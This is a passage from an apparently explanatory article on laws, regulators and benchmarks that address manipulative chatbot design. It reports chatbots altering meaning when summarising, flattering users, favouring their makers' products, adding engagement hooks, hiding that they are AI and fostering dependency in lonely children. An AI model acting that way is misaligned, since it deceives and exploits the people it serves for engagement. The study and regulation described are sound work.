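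The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that people would still have to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred features that people have to turn on. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is a poor guide to what users in general want. But an off switch does little for people who haven't noticed a problem. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the people who stayed for "one more thing" didn't mind it enough to leave, and few would probably have looked for a setting.

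The proposal also does little for the tired user. Article 12 would ban ads targeted by profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 contains no such ban. Sibony and colleagues welcome another clause, which recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Tiredness after a twelve-hour shift probably wouldn't meet that test, though a recent bereavement might.

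For the most widespread violations, the Commission could itself fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about $3 billion at the rate it was earning in late November, roughly what its ads bring in over a year. Whether companies fear such a fine depends on how likely it is. The Brussels think tank EPC argues in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that enforcement of the existing rules is too complicated and slow to stop the harm. According to DSA Observatory (2026), the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, doesn't address addictive design as such and gives consumers no concrete rights against platforms over it.

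### Rules for children and companion chatbots

The most direct proposed restriction on ordinary anticipation applies only to children. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, would by default bar companion apps and general chatbots open to minors from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations. An enforcer would only have to show that the chatbot had reused such information. Under that default, a 15-year-old vegetarian would have to mention the diet in every new conversation. The proposal makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss a warning the next day.

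Companies would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", which is much harder to judge. Roeingh imagines a companion that tells a lonely child it missed them, promises always to be there, and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people. Companies would have to predict this before launch, and what is likely to create dependency might differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

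California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is already in force but requires less. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), it covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance. ChatGPT is hard to classify because people use it for both spreadsheets and companionship.

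Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and a minor who used a chatbot that much would rarely see the reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without having to prove manipulation.

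An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that clause, so the final law does not stop companion apps from pressing adults to keep chatting. A similar law in New York applies only if a chatbot remembers users, asks them unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, so it would not cover a proactive assistant that only asks about dinner.

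### Broken promises and unexpected inferences

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they make money from engagement and test for harm to children. The FTC uses inquiries like this to gather information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

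To act against a company, the FTC would have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A chatbot's slight bias towards expensive shoes would probably not qualify. Deception can be easier to prove if the company has made a clear promise. If advertising did influence ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could point to OpenAI's statements that it doesn't, but would need to show that those statements were likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. A voluntary promise can become enforceable in this way, although someone would first have to find out that the company had broken it.

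Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks what a company has inferred about a person and whether that person could have expected the inference. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, concludes that language models create no new data protection requirements for advertising but may change how companies need to apply the existing ones. Companies need to understand which inferences influence the choice of an ad. Users must be able to recognise ads and understand how their prompts and earlier interactions may affect those ads.

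Suppose an ad system infers from requests for light dinners that someone has an eating disorder. UK law gives health information special protection, and a company would normally need explicit consent to use it for advertising. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could act on records of how the company used the data, without proving that the ad manipulated anyone. The company couldn't blame its software, because the regulator says organisations remain accountable for what their AI agents do. But the rules would allow a clearly labelled noodle ad aimed at tired people, provided the company had handled their data lawfully.

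None of these laws imposes a general duty of loyalty, which would let an enforcer act on a conflict of interest without proving harm or deceit.

### Tests that outsiders can run

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early test for dark patterns in language models. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour in 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models also judged the answers.

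| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Average share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | 29% |
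| Sycophancy | Is dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The high rates partly reflect prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. Brand bias ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Kran and colleagues concluded that some models were "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but a model's answers can't show whether the bias was deliberate.

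They also had no access to the private system prompts that companies use in their products. If a system prompt caused ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026, a test like this one would have missed them.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.2 million messages that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, looking for small talk that had led ChatGPT to break one of the researchers' rules for social behaviour. They kept 322 opening messages and added 647 that language models had rewritten from other conversations. Together, these messages allow 3,147 checks of whether a reply breaks a particular rule.

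The rules forbid, for example, unsolicited flattery, invented life stories and posing as a replacement for human relationships. They also forbid "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. The researchers published the messages and results for 22 models in May 2026, and later added four models released in September.

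Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks, at 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%, the most of any model, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba still failed about 60%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer made almost no difference. The test doesn't measure how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already led older models to misbehave.

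Companies could have trained their newer models on the published messages, so Huang and colleagues also tested the models on 229 longer, unpublished conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again came first and second, though they failed more checks (20.1% and 24.0%). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. Testing only first replies would have made both Claude models look better than they were.

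The overall score is also a poor measure of exploitation because it combines nine rules. The four September models all imitated human speech less than their predecessors. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed 16 percentage points more often to disclose that it was an AI when users seemed to think it was a person. A company could improve its score considerably by removing its chatbot's "ums" without changing its engagement hooks.

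Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues measured something closer to autonomy in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). They scored assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging people to learn. Support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Behaviour that scores well may also have side effects that the test doesn't measure. For instance, clarifying questions raise an assistant's score, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiment they made people more likely to accept faulty answers.

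### Where the tests can go wrong

The rule against engagement hooks is hard to apply because useful offers, even unrequested ones, often prolong the conversation just as exploitative ones do. If the dinner planner's chatbot adds "I can turn this menu into a shopping list", a strict judge might call that a hook. Huang and colleagues want to catch designs that mainly prolong use rather than make the chatbot more useful, but a judge who sees only the reply has to guess whether the user would find a shopping list useful.

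Judges may also mistake warmth for manipulation. The rules forbid a chatbot to express emotions or to say "we" in a way that suggests it is human. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the flattering verdict swayed people, not the friendly tone. A chatbot that says "I'm so sorry, but I think you were wrong" could therefore fail a check while giving honest advice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation indicates a risk but doesn't prove harm, and they would let informed adults override the rules.

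Even a fairly accurate judge can raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950. It would flag 140 replies, 95 of them wrongly. Regulators could use such a judge to choose which conversations to read, but not to decide whom to fine.

Huang and colleagues checked their main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, against models from OpenAI and Google, which produced almost the same ranking. This makes it unlikely that the judge favoured its own maker, but all three models could share a mistaken idea of what counts as manipulation. The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators, which is a better safeguard, but the annotators belonged to their research group and judged the replies as outsiders. People who had used the chatbot for months might judge them differently.

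None of these tests follows real users over time. Even the longer conversations in EUDAIMONIA have two to five turns, too few to show whether a keen cook gradually loses interest in cooking or Roeingh's lonely child stops calling friends. Testers could program a simulated user to come back every day for six months, but they would have to decide in advance how that user responds to influence, which is what they want to find out.

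### What access for auditors would change

Companies have records that outsiders lack, including what each user saw, what the user did next and whether they were still using the product a year later. They also have records of which system prompts and reward signals they tried, and what their staff said about them. Regulators can demand some of these records, as the FTC did. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, and lawmakers could extend this to every large chatbot.

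A company's internal records could supply the proof that the laws require. Under Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, an enforcer would have to show that the company could reasonably have foreseen compulsive use. Useful evidence could include the messages in which OpenAI's own specialists said that the April 2025 version of ChatGPT was too eager to keep conversations going. Outside tests could have shown that the model flattered people, but not that the company had been warned.

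To show that a feature changed people's decisions, auditors would need data from an experiment in which the company withheld the feature from a random group of users. If users who got late-night suggestions ordered more takeaways than those who didn't, and were happy about it, the company would have good evidence that it was serving them. Giving auditors access to this data would therefore protect honest companies from suspicion as well as expose dishonest ones.

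Giving auditors access to conversations would also create another way for users' secrets to leak, and people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Auditors could avoid most of this risk by having the company run their analysis on its own computers and send back only totals, much as OpenAI's researchers studied three million conversations without reading them. They would still need a way to check that the company had run the analysis on the complete data.

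Auditors can learn little about a feature's effects on users from a company's records if the company never ran an experiment. Once every user has had the feature for a year, there is no comparison group left. A law that gave auditors access to records would therefore also have to require companies to withhold major new features from a small random group of users, starting at launch.
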